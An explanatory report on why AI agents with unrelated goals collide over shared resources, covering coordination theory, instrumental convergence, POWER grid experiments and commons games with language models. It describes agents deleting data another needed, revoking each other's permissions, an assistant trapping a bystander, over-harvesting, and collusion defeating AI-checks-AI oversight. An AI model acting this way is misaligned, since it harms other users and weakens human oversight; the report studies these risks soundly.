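# Why AI agents with unrelated plans come into conflict, and how adding agents changes the risk

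## What does it mean for the plans of separate AI agents to collide?

An agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment, whether or not anybody meant them to work together. Most of the agents now in the news are large language models (programs that learned from huge amounts of text to produce text) with tools attached, such as a web browser or a command line. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also count self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation as AI agents. Research on multi-agent systems is older than language models. It developed in the 1980s under the name of distributed AI, and one of its standing problems was that agents can interfere with each other's work even when their goals don't conflict.

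Suppose three colleagues at a small online shop share one rented server. Ruth asks her agent to make the website load faster. Omar asks his for a report on the past year's sales by nine the next morning, and Piet asks his to reduce the monthly server bill. Nobody in the office would object to any of these requests. That evening, Piet's agent deletes the order logs older than ninety days and sets the server to switch off between midnight and six. Ruth's agent fills much of the free disk space with ready-made copies of the shop's pages, so that the server doesn't have to build each page on request. By nine the next morning, the website loads faster, though it was offline for six hours, and the server bill is falling. Omar has no report, because his agent needed the deleted logs, the disk space and the overnight server time.

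Each agent's plan consisted of the actions it intended to take, the resources those actions use, and the states of the world they need. The word "intended" applies only loosely to software. Reid and colleagues deliberately use "plans" to mean only outputs that we would associate with planning if a human produced them, and that meaning is enough here. They also describe a language-model agent as repeatedly planning, acting and observing the result, so its plan may change as it works.

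The three goals are unrelated in the strict sense that they are statistically independent. Knowing that Ruth wants fast pages doesn't help you predict what Piet wants, and the two of them are neither partners nor rivals. The goals are linked by shared resources, which are things that several plans use but cannot all use freely, such as the disk, the processors and the order logs. Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, list money, storage space and a person's time as ordinary examples. They also give the less obvious example of reputation, which two divisions of a company share when they deal with the same customer, because what one division does affects the customer's view of the other.

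All three plans were also unconstrained, meaning no rule limited their effects on anyone else's plan. Piet could have given his agent such a rule, but doing so is harder than it looks.

A request in words specifies the few things its author cares about and leaves the rest open. If *n* yes-or-no facts describe the server (such as whether a file exists or a program is running), it can be in 2ⁿ different states. A request that settles *k* of those facts leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states that satisfy it. With a thousand facts and ten of them settled, there are 2⁹⁹⁰ acceptable outcomes, and the old order logs are gone in half of them. Agents do not choose outcomes at random, but deleting old logs is one of the easiest ways to save storage, so an agent looking for ways to free up space will quickly find it.

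A person in the agent's place would fill many of the gaps with common sense, and so will a language model. It will probably leave the customer database alone. But common sense doesn't help when the agent lacks the relevant facts. Old logs look like rubbish to anyone who hasn't heard of Omar's report. Piet hadn't heard of it either, so even a careful list of prohibitions from him would not have covered the logs.

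Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give an example of the same gap, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. They admit that the stakes are very low, but the agent serves its user perfectly and leaves no tables for anyone else. They argue more generally that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Conflict can happen even when interests hardly diverge, as at the online shop, where Omar lost his report.

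### How one plan gets in the way of another

Agents' plans can collide even when the agents don't depend on each other's help. *Main Topics of DAI* (Schupeta, 1992), a review of distributed AI, quotes a distinction the computer scientist Edmund Durfee draws between two groups of agents. Some must work together because their problems are too big for any one of them. Others could each manage alone, "but because they share an environment" they must coordinate. Ruth's, Omar's and Piet's agents are in the second group.

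Malone and Crowston define coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. *Co-ordinating Plans of Autonomous Agents* (von Martial, 1992) covers both intentions that clash and interactions that help. *A resource logic for multi-agent plan merging* (de Weerdt, Bos and colleagues, 2003) starts, as the shop example does, with agents that already have their plans. Most of what goes wrong between two plans falls into four kinds of interference.

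**Both plans use up the same stock.** Suppose the server has 100 gigabytes of free disk. Ruth's agent needs 60 for its ready-made pages, and Omar's needs 70 for a working copy of the sales records. Either plan would fit alone, but together they need 130. In general, plans collide when the amounts they consume, u₁, u₂ and so on, add up to more than the stock S. Waiting does not help, because whatever one plan consumes is no longer available to the other. The same is true of a budget.

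**Both plans need a limited capacity at the same moment.** The server has eight processor cores. Ruth's agent needs six of them for an hour to test the website under load, while Omar's needs five for four hours. If both run at once, they need eleven cores. Here, waiting helps, because the cores become free when a job ends. Malone and Crowston give the example of a workshop in which three workers need one machine. *Working Together*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, uses the example of two people who reach the photocopier at the same time, each with a stack of paper. In a worse variant, which programmers call deadlock, one agent locks the orders file and waits for the customer file, while another has locked the customer file and waits for the orders file. Both wait forever, although either could have finished alone.

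Plans can also clash over facts, even when there are enough resources for every agent. The usual format for describing actions in planning programs helps explain how. STRIPS, a 1971 program that Schupeta calls a kind of "great mother of all planners", popularised this format. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before it starts), an add list (what it makes true) and a delete list (what it makes false). The researcher Michael Georgeff later added a "during" list for whatever must stay true while the action runs.

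**One plan needs a state that the other excludes.** Ruth's website has to be up at three in the morning for customers abroad, but Piet's saving requires the server to be off at that time. The during lists of the two plans therefore contain opposite facts. A bigger disk or faster processors would not resolve this conflict.

**One plan undoes a condition that the other relies on.** Omar's agent starts by reading twelve months of order logs, so the existence of those logs is a precondition of its first step. That condition is also on the delete list of an action by Piet's agent. Whether the plans collide depends on the order of the steps. If Omar's agent had read the logs in the afternoon, the evening's deletion would have done it no harm. This kind of interference is easy to miss because it harms only one of the agents. Piet's agent gets everything it was after and has no reason to check what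 the deletion affected.

Malone and Crowston describe a subtler case of the same problem, in which two programs update one bank balance. Suppose the balance is 100, and one program is adding a deposit of 20 while the other is adding 30. Both read 100. The first writes 120, then the second writes 130, and the deposit of 20 is lost. The two plans are of the same kind, since both only add money, and each would have worked if the balance had not changed between reading and writing.

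These four categories can overlap. Switching the server off at night rules out the state that Ruth's website needs, and it also takes away the processors that Omar's job was going to use. Malone and Crowston call their own list of dependencies only suggestive, and this list should be read the same way.

Plans can also help each other, often without anyone asking for help. *Working Together* takes three such relations from von Martial. In the first, which he called action equality, two agents plan the same action and only one needs to do it. For example, Ruth's and Omar's agents may both plan to back up the database when one backup is enough. In a consequence relation, one agent's side effect achieves another's goal. If Piet's agent compresses the shop's pictures to save storage, the pages load faster, which is the goal Ruth gave her agent. In a favour relation, one agent only makes another's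 task easier. If Ruth's agent adds an index (a lookup aid) to the orders table, Omar's agent still has to run its queries, but they take less time. The slides compare such savings to giving someone a lift to work, which may take the driver no extra effort. An agent that touches only its own files would avoid many collisions but also miss these gains.

### When a collision is not a conflict

Two or more plans collide when they cannot all succeed as they stand, because of what they use or change. A small revision is often enough to resolve the collision. Because the collision is between plans, it can exist before anyone has acted and without any of the agents knowing.

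Air traffic control, a popular test problem in early distributed AI, is a good example. In the version Schupeta describes, aircraft cross the airspace around an airport, each with a limited view of the others. A problem arises when two aircraft's current plans would bring them closer than the minimum separation at some future point. It can be seen in the flight plans before the aircraft get that close. Schupeta calls this a "conflict", but in this report's terms it is a collision between plans. The aircraft then negotiate, and one of them changes course, which resolves the problem.

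Conflict, by contrast, is a contest in which agents with differing goals act against each other, which leaves each of them worse off. Suppose Omar's agent finds that the nightly shutdown killed its job, and cancels the shutdown. Piet's agent sees the cancellation, restores the schedule and removes the other agent's permission to edit it. Omar's agent then looks for another way in. Both are now spending effort on stopping each other, and neither has made progress on the report or the saving. Researchers have studied this in an experiment with three agents on one backend, the server side of an application.

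Most collisions never become conflicts. One agent may wait, try something else on its next turn, or fail and report the failure. Agents can also come into conflict when their plans don't collide. For example, two agents could fight over disk space that was ample for both because each misjudged what the other needed. So the number of collisions doesn't measure how much conflict there is, but it does help show where to look for it, particularly since agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

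A collision lies in the relation between plans, so inspecting one plan will not reveal it. Piet could have read his agent's plan line by line and approved every line. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon meet each other. The complaint has force because such tests cannot reveal collisions. Each of the shop's three agents would have passed a test alone on one server.

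### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most widely used classification of what can go wrong among AI agents comes from Hammond and several dozen colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how the agents' objectives relate.

When agents have the same objective and cooperation is desirable, the failure is miscoordination. Two runners who both want the gold medal do not share an objective in this strict sense, since only one can win it, but relay teammates come closer. Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, which they described as pulling over to the left. A second model described the traffic scene to both.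 The base models, without this training, failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. These models are several generations old and the researchers trained in the disagreement on purpose, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often real cars would clash. But the experiment does show that two drivers with the same goal can block an ambulance even when each follows a sensible rule.

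Hammond and colleagues call the failure conflict when the agents' objectives differ but overlap, and they use the word much more broadly than the sense given above. They count as conflict any outcome in such a setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. By that standard the shop had a conflict on the first evening, although no agent had acted against another. If Omar's agent had done its work in the afternoon, Omar would have had his report and Piet the same saving. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that others use the word more narrowly. Their broad sense is reasonable for their purpose, which is to catch every failure to cooperate, but it blurs the difference between agents that waste an opportunity and agents that attack each other.

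This scheme recognises identical, mixed and opposed objectives, with no separate category for unrelated goals. Omar's and Piet's agents have unrelated goals, which count as mixed because the agents share a server. On separate servers, the agents would not be playing a game with each other. Wholly opposed objectives cannot lead to a failure of cooperation, because if every gain for one side is a loss for the other, no outcome is better for both.

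Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms others or defeats a purpose their users rely on. The standard example is a group of firms that keep prices high at their customers' expense. Collusion between AI systems is a further worry because several schemes for keeping AI safe use one system to check another and depend on the two not working together. The plans of colluding agents need not collide, since they can fit together very well and still harm somebody outside the group.

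Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and greater ability may make the results worse.

Other researchers have adopted this division. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks drawn from many earlier lists, uses the same three failures and warns of agents that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, presents the division alongside a list of fourteen ways agent teams fail, which Cemri and colleagues compiled from more than 1,600 records of teams at work. The list includes poor specifications and a lack of final checks. Many of the fourteen are plain incompetence, which fits awkwardly into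 a scheme based on objectives.

Hammond and colleagues allow for incompetence in their list of seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three failures: information asymmetries (one agent has information that another lacks), network effects (small changes spread through many connected agents), selection pressures (training and competition favour bad habits), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has), and multi-agent security (new openings for attack). Information asymmetry caused most of the damage at the online shop. Piet's agent was about to delete old logs that Omar's agent needed, and neither agent had information about the other's plan.

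## Why do agents with unrelated goals end up competing for the same things?

Ruth, Omar and Piet asked their agents for three unrelated things, yet all three plans drew on the same disk and the same night of server time. There is a general argument for expecting such overlap, though this case might just be bad luck in a small office. The argument starts from instrumental goals, which are things an agent pursues because they help it reach other goals. A few of these, such as money, computing time and freedom of action, help with almost anything.

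### From one agent to several

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, almost regardless of what their designers built them to do. He warned that a system with a harmless goal may therefore still cause harm. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later paper on his website, gives the example of a chess robot, which has a reason to acquire computing resources to run its algorithms and money to pay for chess books and tutors.

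*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same means, because those means help achieve a wide range of final goals (goals an agent values for their own sake) in a wide range of situations. Bostrom paired this with the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both are right, you can guess some of what a capable agent will pursue without knowing its final goal. The usual candidates are staying in operation, keeping its present goals, gathering resources and information, thinking better, and keeping its options open.

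All this describes what a single agent has reason to want. Competition takes one more premise, because agents can want the same means without getting in each other's way. Information is on the list, for example, and two agents can read the same file with no loss to either. They can't share disk space that way. So the argument for several agents is that most goals call for the same few means, that some of those means are scarce and hard to share, and that agents with unrelated goals will therefore often meet over them. A keen gardener and a keen pianist have no quarrel about gardens or pianos, but if they share a household budget they may well quarrel about money. (How often two plans picked at random will overlap depends on how many agents there are and how much each one uses.)

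### A measure of how useful a position is

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tried to measure this effect in simulations. They started from POWER, a quantity that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues had defined for a single agent. It is written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. The POWER of a position is the value an agent could attain from there, averaged over many possible goals, so a position that would serve the agent well for most of those goals has high POWER.

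A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state *s* of the world a number. V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps ahead has its value multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value, while at γ = 0.1 it is worth practically nothing. With E standing for the average over all the goals under consideration,

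POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward the agent gets just for starting in s, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each cell in a three-by-three grid has a random reward between 0 and 1, and an agent that can step in four directions or stay put looks only one step ahead. Its POWER is then the average value of the highest reward among the *k* cells it could be in next, which is k/(k + 1). The agent has three choices in a corner, four at an edge and five in the centre. Its POWER is therefore 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 respectively, so the centre is the best place for it to be before its goal is known.

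Extending this to two agents is awkward, because how well each can do depends on what the other does, and there may be several stable combinations of behaviour with nothing to choose between them. Harris and Suo got round the problem by letting the agents learn in turn. Agent H, which stands for a human, first learns the best course of action for each possible goal while the other agent moves at random. They then freeze H's behaviour, πₕ. Agent A, which stands for a powerful AI, learns its own best behaviour, πₐ, against the frozen H. The two measures are

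POWERₕ(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[Vₕ(s | πₕ, πₐ) − Rₕ(s)]

POWERₐ(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[Vₐ(s | πₐ, πₕ) − Rₐ(s)]

where the average now runs over pairs of goals, one for each agent. (The main text of the posts subtracts Rₐ(s) in H's formula. That is evidently a slip, since the technical appendix has Rₕ(s).) H's value here is not the best it could attain, because H formed its habits before A could plan.

Two correlations describe the relationship between the agents. The first, β, compares their rewards, so β = 1 means identical goals and β = 0 means unrelated ones. The second, α, compares their POWERs across all the states. If α is positive, states that are useful to one agent tend to be useful to the other, and if it is negative, they tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo set β and then calculate α.

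### Two agents on nine cells

In the smallest experiment, each agent stands on one of nine cells, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The agents can share a cell and pass through each other.

When their goals are identical, H's POWER is highest with both agents in the centre. It is slightly higher when H is in a corner and A is in the centre (0.921) than when their positions are reversed (0.914), because A is more capable and wants the same things. Here α is exactly 1, because two agents that always receive the same reward at the same moment must agree on the value of every state.

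With unrelated goals, H has the most POWER when it is in the centre and A is stuck in a corner. Wherever H stands, it tends to have less POWER when A has more options. A's POWER depends on its own position and hardly at all on H's. The correlation between the two agents' POWER (α) is about −0.5, even though the correlation between their goals (β) is zero. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

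More freedom for A leaves H worse off even when neither can block the other, because each reward in the experiment depends on both agents' positions and H controls only its own. H's goal might be to stand at the window while A is at the door. Suppose again that H looks one step ahead. If A has three possible moves, each of H's choices is worth the average of three random numbers. If A has five, it is worth the average of five. Averages of more numbers tend to lie closer to one half, so the best of H's choices tends to be worth less when A has more moves.

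The grid experiment supports only a conditional claim, that unrelated goals put agents at odds when those goals concern the same part of the world. It doesn't show how often unrelated goals overlap in this way. The agents competed because both had a stake in the same joint state, roughly as Omar and Piet both had a stake in the order logs. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the two agents, which can pass through each other, would not have affected one another, and α would have been zero.

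Harris and Suo also tested goals between the two extremes by giving the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent ones otherwise. They found that α reached zero when β was about 0.2, so on this grid the agents' goals had to be somewhat alike for them to stop being rivals overall. The figure depends heavily on this way of mixing goals and shouldn't be applied to other settings. Agents can also compete over particular things even when α is positive. Two friends who build together in the video game Minecraft may gain from each other's freedom overall, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

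### The maze and the blocked corridor

Harris and Suo ran the larger experiment in a maze of 31 cells, always with unrelated goals. They ran it once with agents that could share a cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states, and once with a rule against sharing, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930. They also compared short-sighted agents with far-sighted ones. The table gives α for each case.

| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
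|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Every value is negative, so the agents were rivals in all four cases. The rule against sharing made short-sighted agents less rivalrous, even though it let them obstruct each other. Without the rule, H has more POWER when A is right beside it in a corridor (0.680) than when A is at a junction further away (0.653), because A has fewer options in a corridor. Under the rule, A's body blocks one of H's moves when they are side by side, so H's POWER there falls to 0.640, while its POWER with A at the junction barely changes, at 0.651. A also loses options when it is beside H. Both agents therefore do better at a distance, and this shared interest slightly offsets their rivalry.

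Far-sighted agents became more opposed under the same rule because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. A's POWER was highest, and H's was low, when H was inside the corridor and A was two steps from being able to seal the exit. As Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9, which surprised them. Below that, A gained no visible advantage from being near the exit.

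A has no interest in H's failure itself. It probably gains from H's confinement because its rewards depend on where H stands, so when H can reach only a few cells, A decides more of the joint state by itself. The corridor is the most worrying result of the series because holding another agent back was useful for a wide range of goals unrelated to that agent's goals. However, far-sighted agents were less opposed than short-sighted ones when sharing was allowed, and the rule against sharing only brought them to the same level, so the table doesn't show that far-sighted agents are more opposed to each other.

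In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found a close parallel involving an assistant, the simulated user it served and a bystander. They trained the assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", roughly how much the user's actions determine what happens next, without telling it anyone's goal. The user and the bystander earned separate rewards for reaching a goal square, which had room for both. In one layout, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway, which freed the user but shut the bystander in. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside.

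Yang and colleagues then moved the goals around to make 110 versions of that layout. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them, including versions where the two people had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not use the box to block the way. In a separate layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so. Training the assistant on both people's empowerment largely removed the harm but lowered the user's reward.

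These results make it less likely that corridor-blocking was a quirk of one maze. They are weaker evidence that ordinary goals lead to corridor-blocking, because the assistant was trained with someone's power as its only objective. Yang and colleagues also designed the layouts by hand and started the user trapped in a corner to sharpen the contrast. They report that the effect requires a bottleneck.

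The experiments by Harris and Suo have limits that make the sign of α safer to rely on than its size. There are only two agents, in worlds of nine and 31 cells. A adapts completely to H, while H keeps acting as though A moved at random. Harris and Suo chose this deliberately to model an AI that learns much faster than people do, but it is a poor model of three office agents that all revise their plans as they work. Both agents also see the whole state, whereas Piet's agent knew nothing of Omar's report. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal. They ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up a handful, and in early tests the results depended fairly strongly on how A behaved while H was learning.

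### Objections to convergence

Several philosophers doubt the convergence thesis. Tarsney (2025) accepts part of it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He imagines an agent with a randomly generated final goal, and counts one option as giving more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. If an option widens that range in every direction, any agent that cares about anything will take it. He thinks money, energy and computing time may come close to doing this, although that involves a good deal of idealisation.

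Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then the ranking can fail. Tarsney's proof covers any number of outcomes, but an example with four shows why. Suppose one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, with the other three at a sixth each. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is content with the rest will choose the first option, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that cares only about achieving one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a half chance of success instead of a third. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices. Tarsney adds that in a world of many strong agents, where grabbing power is risky and uses up resources, convergence may be of little help in predicting what they will do.

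That is a good reason not to infer that two agents will fight over some particular thing just because their goals are unrelated. But agents can compete for a server without any drive for power. Each only has to use disk space when doing so helps it and has no downside for it. We also don't usually have to guess at the goals, since Ruth and Omar put theirs in writing, and anyone can work out what the tasks consume. Tarsney also points out that one agent can have more power without another having less. If everyone in a group of friends ordering pizza would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has complete power over the toppings. He expects one agent's power to at least partly limit another's when they want different things and won't defer to each other, so their willingness to give way matters as much as their goals.

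Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly selected desires, but its list is shorter than Bostrom's. Agents with such desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep options open. The list doesn't include gathering resources, but these tendencies are still enough to cause trouble on a shared server. An agent that reserves twice the processor time it expects to need, in case its job overruns, is leaving less to chance. The assistant that booked every restaurant in town was doing the same.

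Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates three claims of very different strength: that money or power helps with many goals, that many agents would pursue them, and, much more strongly, that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

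This is a serious objection to predictions of catastrophe, but it does little to weaken the argument about competition, because Thorstad grants that most of us pursue money sometimes and hopes himself to be paid every month. People who want nothing more than a monthly salary still compete for jobs. His point about scruples matters more for how agents compete than for whether they do. As evidence that AI systems have scruples, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. One chatbot's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence of how an agent would act in the middle of a task. Scruples, like common sense, also can't restrain an agent that doesn't know about the harm.

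Another of Thorstad's objections concerns theorists' argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown because a system that is off has only one state left to it. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If we go by the number of options, most goals now favour Dreamland. If we accept that result, the danger has an easy cure. If we reject it because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of options was never a good guide. POWER, Harris and Suo's measure, has the same weakness because it gives every state its own random reward. For the one-step agent in the corner of the grid, splitting one neighbouring cell into a hundred nearly identical ones would raise its POWER from 0.75 to 0.99 without giving it anything new to do. Thorstad also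 objects that a tendency among most possible goals is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when its makers chose its goals and trained it accordingly.

Both points are sound objections to using POWER to predict what real agents will do. They don't affect the simpler argument for competition, which doesn't depend on averaging over imaginary goals. Ruth's and Omar's agents together still need more disk space than the server has, however we divide up the states.

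### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Another objection comes from biology. Rivals with different goals seldom fight until one destroys the other. Some benefit each other. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, and most ignore each other, as people and plankton do. On this view, greater ability need not make conflict more likely, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as attack.

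This is a sound warning against assuming that competition ends in destruction, and it fits the earlier observation that most collisions never become conflicts. But avoiding a rival still means giving something up because of competition, as when a diver leaves a good site because of the jellyfish. (Bargaining theory addresses whether rivals can find terms that suit both better than a fight.) The tally is also somewhat misleading, because it covers only living species, which are the ones that did not lose, and most of the pairs in it never compete for anything scarce, whereas agents on one server do.

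Indifference gives the least protection of the three. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the world. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that always returns what the agent put in and sometimes yields more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and the extra resources would be worth something elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. An agent that cares a little, so that the region's condition matters to it by at most an amount *c*, will still strip the region whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*. Indifference is safe only when the resources aren't worth the effort of collecting them.

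Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to the way he grinds coffee beans every morning, since he cares little about the beans. He adds that designers could simply give the human region a large weight. That would work where they know in advance what needs protecting. At the shop, the old logs in effect had a weight of zero, and deleting them freed far more resources than it used.

### When unrelated goals do not compete

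The simplest way to avoid conflict is to have enough of the resource for every plan, even at the busiest moment. But whether there is enough depends on how much the agents try to use, as well as on the size of the resource. Ruth's agent could fill almost any disk with ready-made pages, because its goal of "faster" has no natural stopping point.

Modest goals help for that reason. Once Omar's report is finished, his agent can give back the space. An agent with a modest goal also has little to gain from a larger share. Modest goals are a less reliable safeguard when the agent also tries to make success certain, since it can keep collecting spare capacity long after it has enough.

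Agents can also use separate resources. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that theories of power-seeking define power relative to a given environment and usually ignore the agent's choice of where to operate. If a model includes only Earth, seeking power looks like seeking control on Earth. In the office example, giving each agent its own server would have saved Omar's logs and his disk space. But it would also have tripled the number of servers on the bill Piet was trying to reduce, so the agents would have competed less over the disk and more over the budget.

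Short reach is the least straightforward of these conditions. Only agents that planned far ahead blocked corridors, which suggests that short-sighted agents are safer to have around. But in the maze without blocking, the short-sighted pair was more opposed than the far-sighted pair. Limiting what an agent can do doesn't guarantee safety either. When Yang and colleagues let their assistant push boxes but not pull them, it became less useful to the user and harmed the bystander about as much as before. The risk seems to depend on whether the agent can reach the particular things that others need. Piet's agent, for example, could have ruined Omar's report with only the permission to delete files.

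## How can reasonable use by each agent overload a resource they share?

A shared resource is overloaded when total demand for it exceeds its capacity, which can happen even if no single agent asks for much. For example, if ten agents each need an eighth of a server's capacity, together they need a quarter more than the server has.

Agents can deplete a shared stock that takes time to recover, such as fish in a lake, or overload a service when too many use it at once. A related failure, deadlock, can stop every agent even when there is enough of the resource for all of them. These failures can happen even when no agent is hostile or behaves oddly.

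### Why everyone takes too much

Suppose *n* agents share a server that slows down as they use it more. Let X be their total use, on a scale where 0 is an idle server and 1 is a server so slow that it is worthless. Each unit of use is then worth 1 − X, and an agent that uses xᵢ gets a payoff of

xᵢ(1 − X)

The agents' payoffs add up to X(1 − X), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when X is one half.

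An agent that considers only its own payoff will not stop there. If it uses slightly more, it gains 1 − X for each extra unit, but it also loses xᵢ, because the work it was already doing gets slower. It keeps adding use until the gain and the loss are equal, at xᵢ = 1 − X. The same holds for every agent, so they all use the same amount *x*, and the total is *nx*. Putting that into the equation gives x = 1 − nx, or

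x = 1/(n + 1)

Total use is then n/(n + 1), and total value is n/(n + 1)², which is 4n/(n + 1)² as a share of the best possible total. A lone agent gets 100 per cent of that best total, because all the slowdown it causes falls on its own work. Two agents together get 89 per cent, four get 64 per cent and ten get 33 per cent.

With four agents, each uses 0.2 and gets a payoff of 0.04. If each used 0.125 instead, each would get 0.0625. But that arrangement is unstable because any one agent can raise its payoff to about 0.098 by using 0.3125 while the other three stay at 0.125, which cuts their payoffs to about 0.039.

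The result depends on several assumptions. Each agent ignores the harm it does to the others, whereas a single agent serving everyone would take that harm into account. (In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that teams of Claude Opus 5 agents got 30 per cent of the best possible value from a shared computing budget, against 64 per cent for one agent serving every user.) The server also slows down from the first unit of use, whereas many real servers run at full speed until they are nearly full. Capacity stays fixed as agents join, and there are no quotas, prices or binding agreements. The agents choose only once, so none of them faces the consequences in a later round.

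### Using up something that grows back

That last assumption fails for a resource that regrows. An agent that will need fish next year has a selfish reason to leave some in the lake.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would act on that reason. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the agents can take a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery is finished. The agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

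Most of the 15 models never made the resource last twelve months. Several emptied it in the first month, which gave each agent 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have had over the year. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3 per cent. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also made the resource last longer.

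Those models are now old, and some later results are much better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) ran a similar game with four equal agents. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o sustained the resource for all twelve rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in 40 per cent of runs. But this game is easier, because each agent receives a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. Taking one more unit earns an agent 1 point but reduces its own share by 0.75 points, so the temptation is small. Equality also mattered, because GPT-5 groups failed in every run when one agent could choose last and take as much as it liked.

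Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, kept the five agents and the lake but gave each agent a minimum catch of seven units a round, or 35 in total. When the lake could yield 50, the fishery lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs across eight models. In another version, the lake shrank until it could yield only 32.5. All the agents could still meet their minimum over the whole game if they saved during the good rounds, but the fishery lasted in only 20 per cent of runs. Letting the agents pass their own laws raised survival to 85 per cent in the first version and 22.5 per cent in the second. Newer models can therefore manage a shared resource fairly well when it is plentiful, but most groups still fail when there is a small shortage.

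Expecting others to overuse a shared resource can make the overuse worse. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B that could not message each other. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted for 26.5 per cent of the game on average. Telling the agents to predict each other's next actions raised this only to 32.2 per cent, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. When the prompt instead told each agent to work out a division of the resource from the situation and its own label (A0 to A4), the resource lasted for 85.2 per cent of the game.

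The evidence suggests that agents overload shared resources at least partly through short-sightedness rather than selfishness. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared reserve, and told each only to keep its own supply running. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal, but all three overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent higher. Such a reserve renews fastest when it is about half full, so by draining it below that level, the agents reduced their own later supply.

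Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what self-interested users would do if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. These users would have sustained the reserve, since the rules let them cut their demand. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, which could not see each other's withdrawals and did not have the equations. Still, it shows that self-interested agents can preserve a shared resource if they value the future enough.

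### More demand than a service can handle at once

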